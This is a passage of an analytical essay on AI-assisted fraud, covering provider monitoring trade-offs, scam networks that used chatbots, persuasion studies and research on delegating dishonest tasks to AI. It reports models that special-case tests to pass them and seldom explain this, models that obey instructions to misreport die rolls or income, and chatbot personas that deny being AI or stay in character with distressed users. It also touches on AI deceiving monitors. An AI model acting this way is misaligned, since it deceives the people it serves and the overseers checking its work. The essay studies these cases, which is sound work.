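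The game also differs from malicious use because the AI worked against the people, who wanted to win and could react when its advice failed. Their falling trust may have helped the monitors. A fraudster and his agent want the same result, so he has no reason to lose trust in it or complain while the scheme is going well. The victims' reactions would be more informative, but the record usually doesn't include them. A monitor that did well in the game could therefore miss the fraud. Musaffar and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other tasks or to an AI that learns to deceive the monitor.

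### Blind spots and the price of closing them

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule and that the company changed course within three months. The objections were reasonable, because banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that outsiders may not be allowed to see, and a promise that the provider's staff will rarely look at it may not satisfy a regulator.

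Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems search them for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff can review them without any Anthropic employee seeing the content. This is a sensible way to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. But if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, the warning goes to the wrongdoers, a weakness that approval prompts share. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use some of Anthropic's strongest models with no retention.

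OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, also searches across related requests without showing them to staff. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem and can act against the account. This is better suited to handling a dishonest customer, but OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether an alarm was false. An honest customer may have to hand over the private material to prove its innocence.

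In severe cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models and let staff read what its classifiers flag. It promises to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to honest businesses, but it would also give a customer who is misusing the models time to move elsewhere.

Consumers have less choice. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans before the 30-day rule, and its new system is for organisations. Large companies have negotiated more privacy than most individuals can get, even though individuals may tell a chatbot equally sensitive things.

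Mistakes are also hard for individuals to challenge. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of more than three years says their account was suddenly suspended and their appeals received only automated replies. The complaint illustrates how such an error can harm someone who relies on the service for work, but it is unverified and doesn't show how common these errors are.

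Closing the gaps between providers would intrude on privacy even more. Companies could pool all their users' requests and look for patterns across services, which would help them detect a person who spreads a scheme over several models. But this would also create a record of what millions of innocent people had asked every major chatbot, and that record would be valuable to thieves and governments. Sharing only the details of known offenders would intrude much less, but it would miss people whom no company yet suspects.

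No agreement between providers would cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Monitoring those models would require inspecting private computers, and a criminal could still use a machine without the monitoring software. Evidence about that part of a hybrid actor's work has to come from victims, banks, online platforms and the police.

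## Fraud run by people and AI together

A fraud victim may see an advert on a social network, move to a messaging app and pay by bank transfer, while the fraudster writes every message with a chatbot. Each company has a different chance to notice the fraud, and some of the best chances come after the chatbot has generated the messages.

### Contact, emotion and extraction

OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. In the ping, the scammer contacts the target, perhaps by text message or through an advert. In the zing, the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement or fear, that makes the target easier to manipulate. In the sting, the scammer gives the target a reason to pay. One message can cover the first two stages, as when a stranger's text offers high pay for a few minutes' work.

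These stages are much older than AI. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of the scammers the company had banned were fitting AI into methods they already used. They mainly wanted translations, messages and social media posts. One group invited people to WhatsApp chats where the scammers posed as about half a dozen investors discussing their trades. They translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

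### "Date Bait"

In February 2026 OpenAI described "Date Bait", an operation that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for an invented dating and escort service, then paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link.

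The receptionist's messages on Telegram came partly from staff using ChatGPT and partly from automation through OpenAI's API. The receptionist invited the man to join a dating platform, where AI-written announcements congratulated imaginary clients on their prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.

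The scammers then invented fees to get one large final payment, which they called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000) to correct a supposed data error. When a man had sent all he could, they blocked him.

| Stage | People's part | AI's part | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Choosing the audience, paying for adverts | Advert text, first receptionist | The social network |
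| Emotion | Some of the conversation | Automated chat, translation, fake announcements | Telegram |
| Extraction | Running the mentor's chats, collecting money | Wording and translating the demands | The bank or payment service |

The model's safeguards had little to act on at most of these points. A capability test would have shown that the model translates well, an ability nobody wants to restrict. OpenAI's usage policy forbade the whole scheme, but the company could enforce the policy only after discovering the scheme. Many of the messages would have looked like flirting or customer service to a filter.

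The scammers' office work was much more revealing. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Unlike the lone rental fraudster in the earlier example, a large fraud operation needs accounts, staff records and translations between supervisors and workers, which are harder to explain innocently than a love letter.

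OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is the scammers' messages to ChatGPT, which suggested that the operation took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify that amount, and employees who report to a demanding boss may exaggerate.

### A tip from WhatsApp

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian network, probably in or near the city of Poipet. Its members ran several kinds of scam at once. Some used dating profiles to build trust before suggesting investments in gold or cryptocurrency. Others posed as gambling companies offering bonuses, or as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share certificates.

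OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can receive complaints from the people a scammer contacts, whereas an AI provider normally deals only with the scammer. OpenAI could see the forged documents and the network's internal administration, and it passed information back to its partners. Companies should find more fraud through this kind of sharing than through sharing among AI companies alone, because at least one partner has contact with victims.

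Targets can also use AI to protect themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate counts uses and doesn't measure money saved or lost. One scammer can send the same AI-written message to thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious text usually protects only themselves.

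### A dating network with 4,700 invented members

A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, automated much more of the conversation. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write the messages of many of their supposed members, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time.

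Users in the United States swiped through profiles. About three-quarters belonged to AI personas, and the rest belonged to real people the studio had recruited as gig workers. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users bought coins to refill it. In Date Bait, the romance prepared a man for later demands, but this studio made money from the conversation itself whenever a persona kept someone writing.

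The averages give a sense of the scale:

2,360,000 messages ÷ 25,000 people ≈ 94 messages per person

2,360,000 messages ÷ 14 days ≈ 169,000 messages a day

If a human writer needs one minute to read a message and type an answer, that person could send 480 messages in an eight-hour shift. The studio would then need about 350 writers at work every day, and would have to employ nearly 500 if each worked five days a week. If the writers pasted in prepared answers at three a minute, about 120 on duty would be enough. These staffing numbers would all fall by roughly half if Anthropic's total includes the users' own messages.

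Criminal groups already have workforces of this size. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined one division of a scam compound in Myanmar that had about 300 staff. About 87% of them, or roughly 260 people, worked on first contact and building trust. Conversations on GTG-15001's scale were therefore already possible without AI, but AI let a software studio hold them without hiring, training and supervising hundreds of writers.

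The studio still needed many people. If the ratio of three personas to one person held across all the profiles, more than 1,500 real people took part, though many may have worked only occasionally. They earned money for each message, video call and social media follow. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time and the worker tapped one to send it, so even users who had matched with a real person were often reading text written by the model.

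These workers were most useful when a user wanted proof that a persona was real. Claude's personas had instructions to deflect requests for photos or video calls, but the gig workers could take live calls and follow users on social media. A user who had had a real call with one member had good reason to believe the others were real too. When no worker was available, the system could substitute a pre-recorded "video". It also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

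### Why the conversations looked innocent

The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, whose customers know they are talking to software and may want the character to stay in role. The same conversation is deceptive if the company has told customers that every member is human. The studio made that promise in its advertising and charged users to receive replies, but neither the advertising nor the payments appeared in the conversation, so Claude could write a warm reply without knowing about them.

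Anthropic concludes that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange. This is true of the complete fraud, but there were some grounds for suspicion. The studio told its personas never to reveal that they were automated, and some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Even without knowing about the coins, a model can recognise that a distressed person may sincerely believe they are talking to a human.

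The software gave clearer evidence than the chats. Anthropic found developer documentation for a screen that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio had also varied the code of its apps so the stores would not link them, and it could hide a browser that sent payments to outside companies. Anthropic passed these details to Apple and Google. It also told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used for reply suggestions and images, because each had seen only a small part of the operation.

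### Checks that look for a person

Many online services try to tell people from bots. Their checks can stop simple automation, but they are much less useful against an operation that uses both people and bots. GTG-15001, for example, could let software handle most of the conversation and bring in a person whenever a user asked for one.

Software can also pass for a person without human help. For an experiment, Gressel and colleagues built an AI agent that sent short, informal messages with pauses and occasional typing errors. Some participants briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the agent forgot a participant's name, an apology for being forgetful was enough.

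Asking directly didn't help either. Gressel and colleagues told three models from 2024 and 2025 to play a human character, then asked each one "Are you an AI?" in five different wordings, 20 times per wording. The models kept up the pretence in all 300 attempts. Providers could train newer models to answer honestly, which would have made GTG-15001's personas much easier to expose. But that training would not help against an altered open-weight model, or when a worker took over the chat to answer the question.

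Video calls are a stronger check, although scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they routinely swapped faces on short calls. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes job interviews in which the sound of a cough or sneeze did not match the video. Such flaws will probably become rarer as the tools improve. Even a perfect deepfake detector would have passed GTG-15001's gig workers, because their faces were real.

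Identity documents have a similar weakness. According to the scam workers, operators often set up dating and social media profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. A stolen or purchased identity can belong to a real person who knows nothing about the fraud. A check might also confirm a gig worker's identity without revealing that software writes most of their messages.

These checks can still make a fraud more expensive by using up human time. If all 25,000 of GTG-15001's users had insisted on a ten-minute live call every week, the studio would have needed about 100 full-time workers to cover more than 4,000 hours of calls each week. Checks work better if they are frequent and refer to earlier conversations, since the worker then has to know what the persona has said. Gressel and colleagues also suggest giving online partners tasks that people do better than AI, such as certain counting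 puzzles. Those puzzles may not stay difficult for AI for long, and a human worker could solve them anyway.

### Remote workers from North Korea

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. Claude helped them invent career histories, prepare for interviews and write code for their employers. Many seemed unable to do the work or communicate professionally in English without Claude's help.

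As in the rental fraud, most of the requests would have looked ordinary, because the fraud was in who was doing the job and where the wages went.

Some groups also divide the job among several people. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a cell whose members invited the researcher into their online workspaces. One recruit, "Jasmine", had no technical skills and had never been interviewed for a job. The cell chose her for her spoken English and used her as a "caller", who attends interviews and client meetings while others do the technical work. Within days of joining, she was talking to a client's chief executive. McKenzie believes an American staffing agency served as a front for the cell.

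Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in interviews. The cell also used a laptop farm, where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running so that workers abroad appear to be in the US. The fraud has spread beyond technology jobs. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* describes applications for work in healthcare, sales and marketing, supported by stolen identities and forged documents.

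In this kind of fraud, different people can supply the fluent interview, the valid identity document and the American delivery address that would reassure most employers. Employers would learn more by checking that the person they interviewed is also doing the work. They could, for instance, call at short notice to discuss code the employee has just submitted. The interviewee might still manage with a chatbot's help, but the group would have to keep that person available all day and informed of what the others had done.

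Employers' reported losses are a poor measure of this fraud. The FBI recorded almost $13 million in losses from job fraud involving AI in 2025, but it says the aim generally appears to be access to companies' private networks. An employer that has paid a salary and received usable work may not report a loss.

### How persuasive the AI is

Two studies suggest that AI-written deception can match or beat deception written by people, though neither compared it with the work of skilled criminals. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI-written emails that impersonate a trusted sender and use details about the recipient. Participants found them more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association.

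Personal details seem to explain part of this. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the better personalised ones tended to arouse less suspicion (the rank correlation was −0.49, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails but in only two of the ten least suspicious.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to human scammers. An archive of phishing emails contains messages that somebody recognised as phishing, and many such emails go out to thousands of people with no personal details. A careful human who had studied the target might have done as well as the AI. The participants who rated the AI-written emails also knew slightly less about phishing than those who rated the human-written ones. The study is better evidence that personal details make an email convincing than that AI writes better than people. AI still matters because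 it can add those details to every message with little effort.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust over a week. They recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that relied mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

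The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Ten of them (about 46%) installed the app that the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the human's. The difference in installs is less certain. In a standard paired test, it is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and some volunteers may simply have preferred one of them.

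Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners had far less practice than professional scammers. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI could get a stranger to reply. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

A scam group may not need an AI that can run the whole scam. In the compounds Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers built trust and then handed the victim to senior staff, who took the money. An AI that replaced only the junior workers would remove most of the human labour. The researchers heard of no group that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

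### What the loss figures can show

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
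| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

(In a business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment.)

The last column almost certainly understates how often scammers use AI, because victims can report only what they notice. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work, yet fewer than 3% of romance complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. The FBI takes the large gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The gap alone is weak evidence, because it would be just as large if most scammers had not used AI, but the interviews support the FBI's explanation.

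Some victims counted in the AI-related losses would have paid a scammer who didn't use AI, so those losses can't all be attributed to AI.

### Adverts and reach

OpenAI found that AI-generated text was probably not the decisive factor in the scam and influence operations it disrupted. In the Date Bait operation, targeted adverts seemed to be a key reason people responded. For social media posts, the account's popularity mattered more than the text, which showed in the very different view counts of tweets from the same batch.

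OpenAI sells the text generator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its comparison of tweets is still reasonable evidence, since similar text reached very different audiences. However, the comparison measured views, not money, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evidence about scams is too fragmentary to compare them reliably.

The finding is compatible with Gressel and colleagues' results, because reach and persuasion affect a scam at different stages:

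money taken = people reached × share who reply × share of those who pay × average payment

Suppose an advert reaches a million people, 0.1% of them reply, 5% of those pay, and the average payment is $2,000. The scam takes $100,000 from 50 people. If AI makes people 2.5 times as likely to pay, roughly the difference in the app experiment, the total rises to $250,000. If the social network then removes the advert after a tenth of its audience has seen it, the total falls to $25,000. Removing an advert early can therefore more than cancel what the scam gains from AI, without anyone having to work out who wrote the messages.

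The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, states that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of views in the European Union. Some used AI-generated or altered images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess the risk, did too little to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk, and provided inadequate tools for reporting them.

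The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the adverts it runs, for instance by verifying advertisers, and to share warning signs with banks. Meta can first examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission then confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

*EU Warns Millions of Facebook and Instagram Scam Ads* (Baran, 2026) reports that Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta removed the other 8%, nearly 13 million adverts, only after someone reported them. The figures exclude scam adverts that Meta never found, and they don't show how many people saw an advert before Meta removed it.

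Verifying advertisers would have the same weakness as other identity checks, because a scam group can set up a front company or pay someone to register as the advertiser. It should still help more than verification on a dating app, because an advertiser needs a way to pay, and a group that wants to reach millions of people has to keep replacing the identities it loses.

### Payments

Payment controls come at the end of a scam, but they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the messages. However, victims of these scams usually authorise the payments themselves, so a bank that checks only whether the real customer is making the transfer will find nothing wrong.

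Scammers also prepare their victims for warnings. The Poipet network told targets to keep conversations secret. Gressel and colleagues found that operators of investment scams often let a victim withdraw a small profit at first. By the time a bank warns the victim, they may trust the scammer and have already received money from the scheme. Holding a large first payment to a new recipient for a day or two might work better than a warning alone, because it gives the victim time to talk to someone else. But it would also delay many honest payments, such as deposits on houses.

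Banks can't control every route that stolen money takes. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that 72% of the investment frauds in the FBI's data involved cryptocurrency, which is often hard to recover once sent. Some victims pay cash into cryptocurrency kiosks, which resemble cash machines. The FBI recorded $389 million in losses involving kiosks in 2025, and people aged 60 or over lost about two-thirds of it. Kiosk operators could limit or delay a new customer's first payments. GTG-15001 took its money in small amounts through in-app purchases and outside payment companies, so a rule aimed at large transfers would have missed it.

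Police can sometimes reach victims before they lose everything. The FBI credits its Operation Level Up with reducing potential losses from cryptocurrency investment scams by more than $500 million since 2024. This figure must be an estimate, because nobody can know exactly how much more the victims would have sent.

Other scammers imitate this kind of help. In an operation OpenAI calls "False Witness", they used ChatGPT to impersonate law firms and American law enforcement, then charged fraud victims fees, promising to recover their money. One of the websites imitated the FBI's complaint centre. Complaints about such recovery scams in 2025 involved $1.4 billion, which may include money some victims had lost in the original fraud. People who have learned to distrust unexpected calls from officials may also ignore a genuine warning.

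### Workers who are victims themselves

A person who commits fraud with AI may have been forced to do it. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The researchers found many of them through charities and survivor networks, so these figures don't estimate what share of scam workers are coerced. The workers described quotas, threats of violence and debts that grew with invented charges, including, in one case, a bill for "breathing seaside air".

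OpenAI found signs of the same treatment in the Poipet network. Users made adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, accommodation and work permits. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions, and in some conversations they mentioned what appeared to be detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances.

Providers can't treat a trafficked worker like the man with the flat, who could stop his fraud whenever he liked. Banning the worker's account may slow the group down, but it won't free the worker, who might be punished for missing a quota. Providers have good reason to close such accounts, but they should also pass evidence of detention to people who can help. Gressel and colleagues recommend that governments give coerced workers legal immunity and support.

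Cost has so far held back automation. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. The researchers expect this to change as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. Groups that switched to software would need fewer captives, but police would lose two of their best sources of evidence, the buildings they can raid and the workers who escape.

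## Delegating to AI and the sense of responsibility

If a fraud group replaces its workers with software, it no longer needs people who might object. Delegation to AI can also affect people who would never join such a group. Someone who asks an AI agent to earn as much as possible, without saying how, may profit when the agent tells a lie that they would not have told.

### Four ways to report a die roll

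*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned 1 cent for each one they reported, rising to 6 cents for each six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Although the sums are tiny, people's honesty in this task predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, such as whether they dodge fares on public transport.

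The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program (not a language model), which they instructed in different ways.

| Who or what reported | What the participant decided | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report after each roll | about 95% | 90–98% |
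| A program following rules | What to report for each of the six possible results | about 75% | 67–81% |
| A program trained on examples | Which of three sets of examples to use | about 50% | 43–60% |
| A program given a goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% | 8–19% |

The three sets of examples contained honest reports, reports that were sometimes too high, and nothing but sixes. The dial had seven positions.

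In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could instead report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, whichever kind of program they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. The people who chose to delegate were about as dishonest as those who had to delegate in the first experiment.

The percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the dial, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have a 14% chance of choosing that position, close to the 15% who chose it in the experiment. Someone who moved the dial one step away from accuracy to earn a few extra cents counted as partly cheating. The main findings held when the researchers repeated their analysis using the size of the reported numbers.

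### Why vague instructions might make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid some profitable lies because they want to see themselves as honest. Participants who cheated by writing rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the lie to the program. In *Tempted to cheat*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

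This explanation can't account for the whole pattern. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, yet about 25% of them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not predicted this difference. Delegating the task may create some moral distance even when the instruction is explicit. Filling in a form in advance may also feel less like lying than misreporting a roll you have just seen.

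Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested the explanation using only the dial. Some of their 788 participants could preview what the program would report at each setting. These participants tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among people without the preview, and predicted their earnings more accurately. But the preview didn't make them more honest. On a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (all sixes), their average setting was 4.3, compared with 4.1 without the preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

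Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When the ends of the dial were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the average setting fell from 4.8 to 3.6. The share of people who chose the honest setting rose from 11% to 30%, and the share who chose the most dishonest one fell from 31% to 20%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people cheated because they didn't know what the program would do, but are compatible with people cheating more readily when they don't have to call it cheating. They also show a weakness in the original comparison, because only the dial described the dishonest option in respectable words, and participants in a paid online experiment might have taken "maximize profit" to be the purpose of the task. Köbis and colleagues had tried another pair of labels with similar results, but those also referred only to profit.

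Developers could apply this finding to the approval prompts built into many agents. An agent could tell a landlord that the listing shows two bedrooms but his notes show one, instead of asking him to approve "an optimised listing". Neither team tested such a prompt.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group risks losing its money unless members contribute enough to a common fund. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task as well as on how people give instructions.

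### Human and AI agents asked to cheat

Köbis and colleagues next had people give instructions in ordinary language. Each of 390 participants wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for an AI model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They could earn a bonus by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

The writers said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from AI models than from people (p = 0.12). Independent raters judged that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, but they also saw no difference between instructions for AI models and instructions for people. The earlier experiments had compared delegating a task with doing it oneself, so much of the moral distance they found may come from delegating to anyone, human or machine.

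The human and AI agents differed much more in their behaviour. When the writer of the instructions wanted every roll reported as a six, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while human agents complied only about 40% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers gave the models the instructions written for people and gave people the instructions written for models.

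A subordinate's refusal is an old safeguard, and the experiment gives a rough estimate of what happens without it. Participants asked for full cheating in 55 of the 390 instructions to machines (about 14%). At that rate, 1,000 similar tasks would include about 140 such requests. Human agents would carry out about 56 of them, and a model that complied 98% of the time would carry out about 137. The number of fully dishonest reports would more than double even if requests for cheating did not increase. It would rise further if cheap AI agents led people to delegate more often.

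Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, AI agents did so 61% of the time and human agents 26% of the time. Both kinds of agent declared the full income in 35% of cases, but human agents declared part of it more often (39%, compared with 4% for AI agents). In this game, people reduced the dishonesty they were asked for more often than the models did, but were no more likely to reject it completely.

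The tax game also gave some evidence that people ask machines to cheat more than they ask humans to. On average, writers wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI agents to declare 82.9%. This difference is statistically significant but small, and independent raters could not detect it in the wording of the instructions.

### Warnings added to the instructions

The researchers also tried to make the models more honest by adding a warning. They tested a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting it. They placed each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message.

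GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations. The other three models still complied with most requests to cheat unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, the milder warnings also worked at the end of the message, except with Llama.

Someone who wants to cheat will not add a ban to their own message. A company that sells tax software could add one automatically because it knows what its customers use the model for. The provider of a general chatbot would find this much harder because it would need a suitable ban for every task that gives people a reason to lie.

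### Cheating by newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the work with current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gave 44 model versions programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because the test contradicted the instructions. The models cheated in 64% of 2,640 attempts, nearly always by adding code for the special case in the test.

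Models differed widely in how often they cheated. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cheated in 87% to 100% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80%. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated once in 60 attempts, and the three Claude 5.5 models never cheated.

These results show that some recent models choose dishonest means to reach an innocent goal. They don't show whether the models would obey a dishonest instruction, because nobody had asked them to cheat. The user also might not find out about the cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models that cheated gave a clear explanation of the problem with the test only 27% of the time.

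Newer models might also refuse more often. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that several open-weight models were more honest in moral dilemmas when they reasoned before answering. Many recent models reason first by default, unlike the four that Köbis and colleagues tested. But a model that avoids lying when the choice is its own might still comply when a user asks it to lie.

### The responsibility gap

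If a model cheats without being told to, it may be hard to say who is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.

With ordinary machines, someone is usually responsible under this principle. If a person burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, because everyone understands what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. When nobody is at fault, society shares the cost, for example through insurance.

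Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. He imagines a pet robot that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that it would gallop. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

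Unlike Matthias's robot, most language models don't change their parameters during a conversation, but his point about prediction still applies. A developer can't list everything a model will do, and a user who asks for working code may not expect a program that merely passes the test.

Lack of control over a particular action doesn't free everyone from responsibility. Matthias acknowledges in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an unpredictable lift without proper warnings. The same reasoning applies to users, who decide whether to run an agent, what access to give it and whether to check its work. The developer, the user and an employer can each be responsible for their own decisions even if none of them controlled the whole outcome. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling powerful companies such as Google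 and Apple.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had too little control to deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a nearby person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation. An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

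Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found a tendency that could produce such misplaced blame. In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, without being told which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they rated a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. This happened even when participants imagined that they were the human member. They apparently saw the AI as less free to make its own decisions.

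The scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. The studies also don't show that the extra blame was unfair, because a person who works with an AI system may have more control than one who works with an equal colleague. The extra blame would be unfair if the person could do little more than confirm the system's decisions.

*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, concludes that restricting an overseer's choices can improve safety but may weaken the grounds for holding that person responsible. An employer that has a worker approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour, with no practical way to reject them, should not expect the worker to take the blame for a bad one.

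### A user who sets only the goal

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system then hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, when the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, people put less blame on the user who had set only the goal, but blamed the AI about as much as before.

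A user may therefore expect others to blame them much less for setting a goal than for ordering a crime. This gives people another reason to keep their instructions vague, besides wanting to see themselves as honest.

But an instruction can be vague even when its meaning is clear to the person who gives it. In the die-roll task, the rolls were fixed, so the program could raise the profit only by misreporting them. A participant who understood the task and set the dial to "maximize profit" was asking for false reports. They could have chosen accuracy instead, and they kept the extra money.

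The objection that such a user remains plainly responsible is convincing. They knew the relevant facts and had an honest alternative, so there is no responsibility gap by Matthias's own test. They are not in a moral crumple zone either, because blaming them would be accurate. Nils Köbis similarly says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview that a machine's involvement does not let the user "off the hook". He also holds developers responsible if they leave out basic safeguards.

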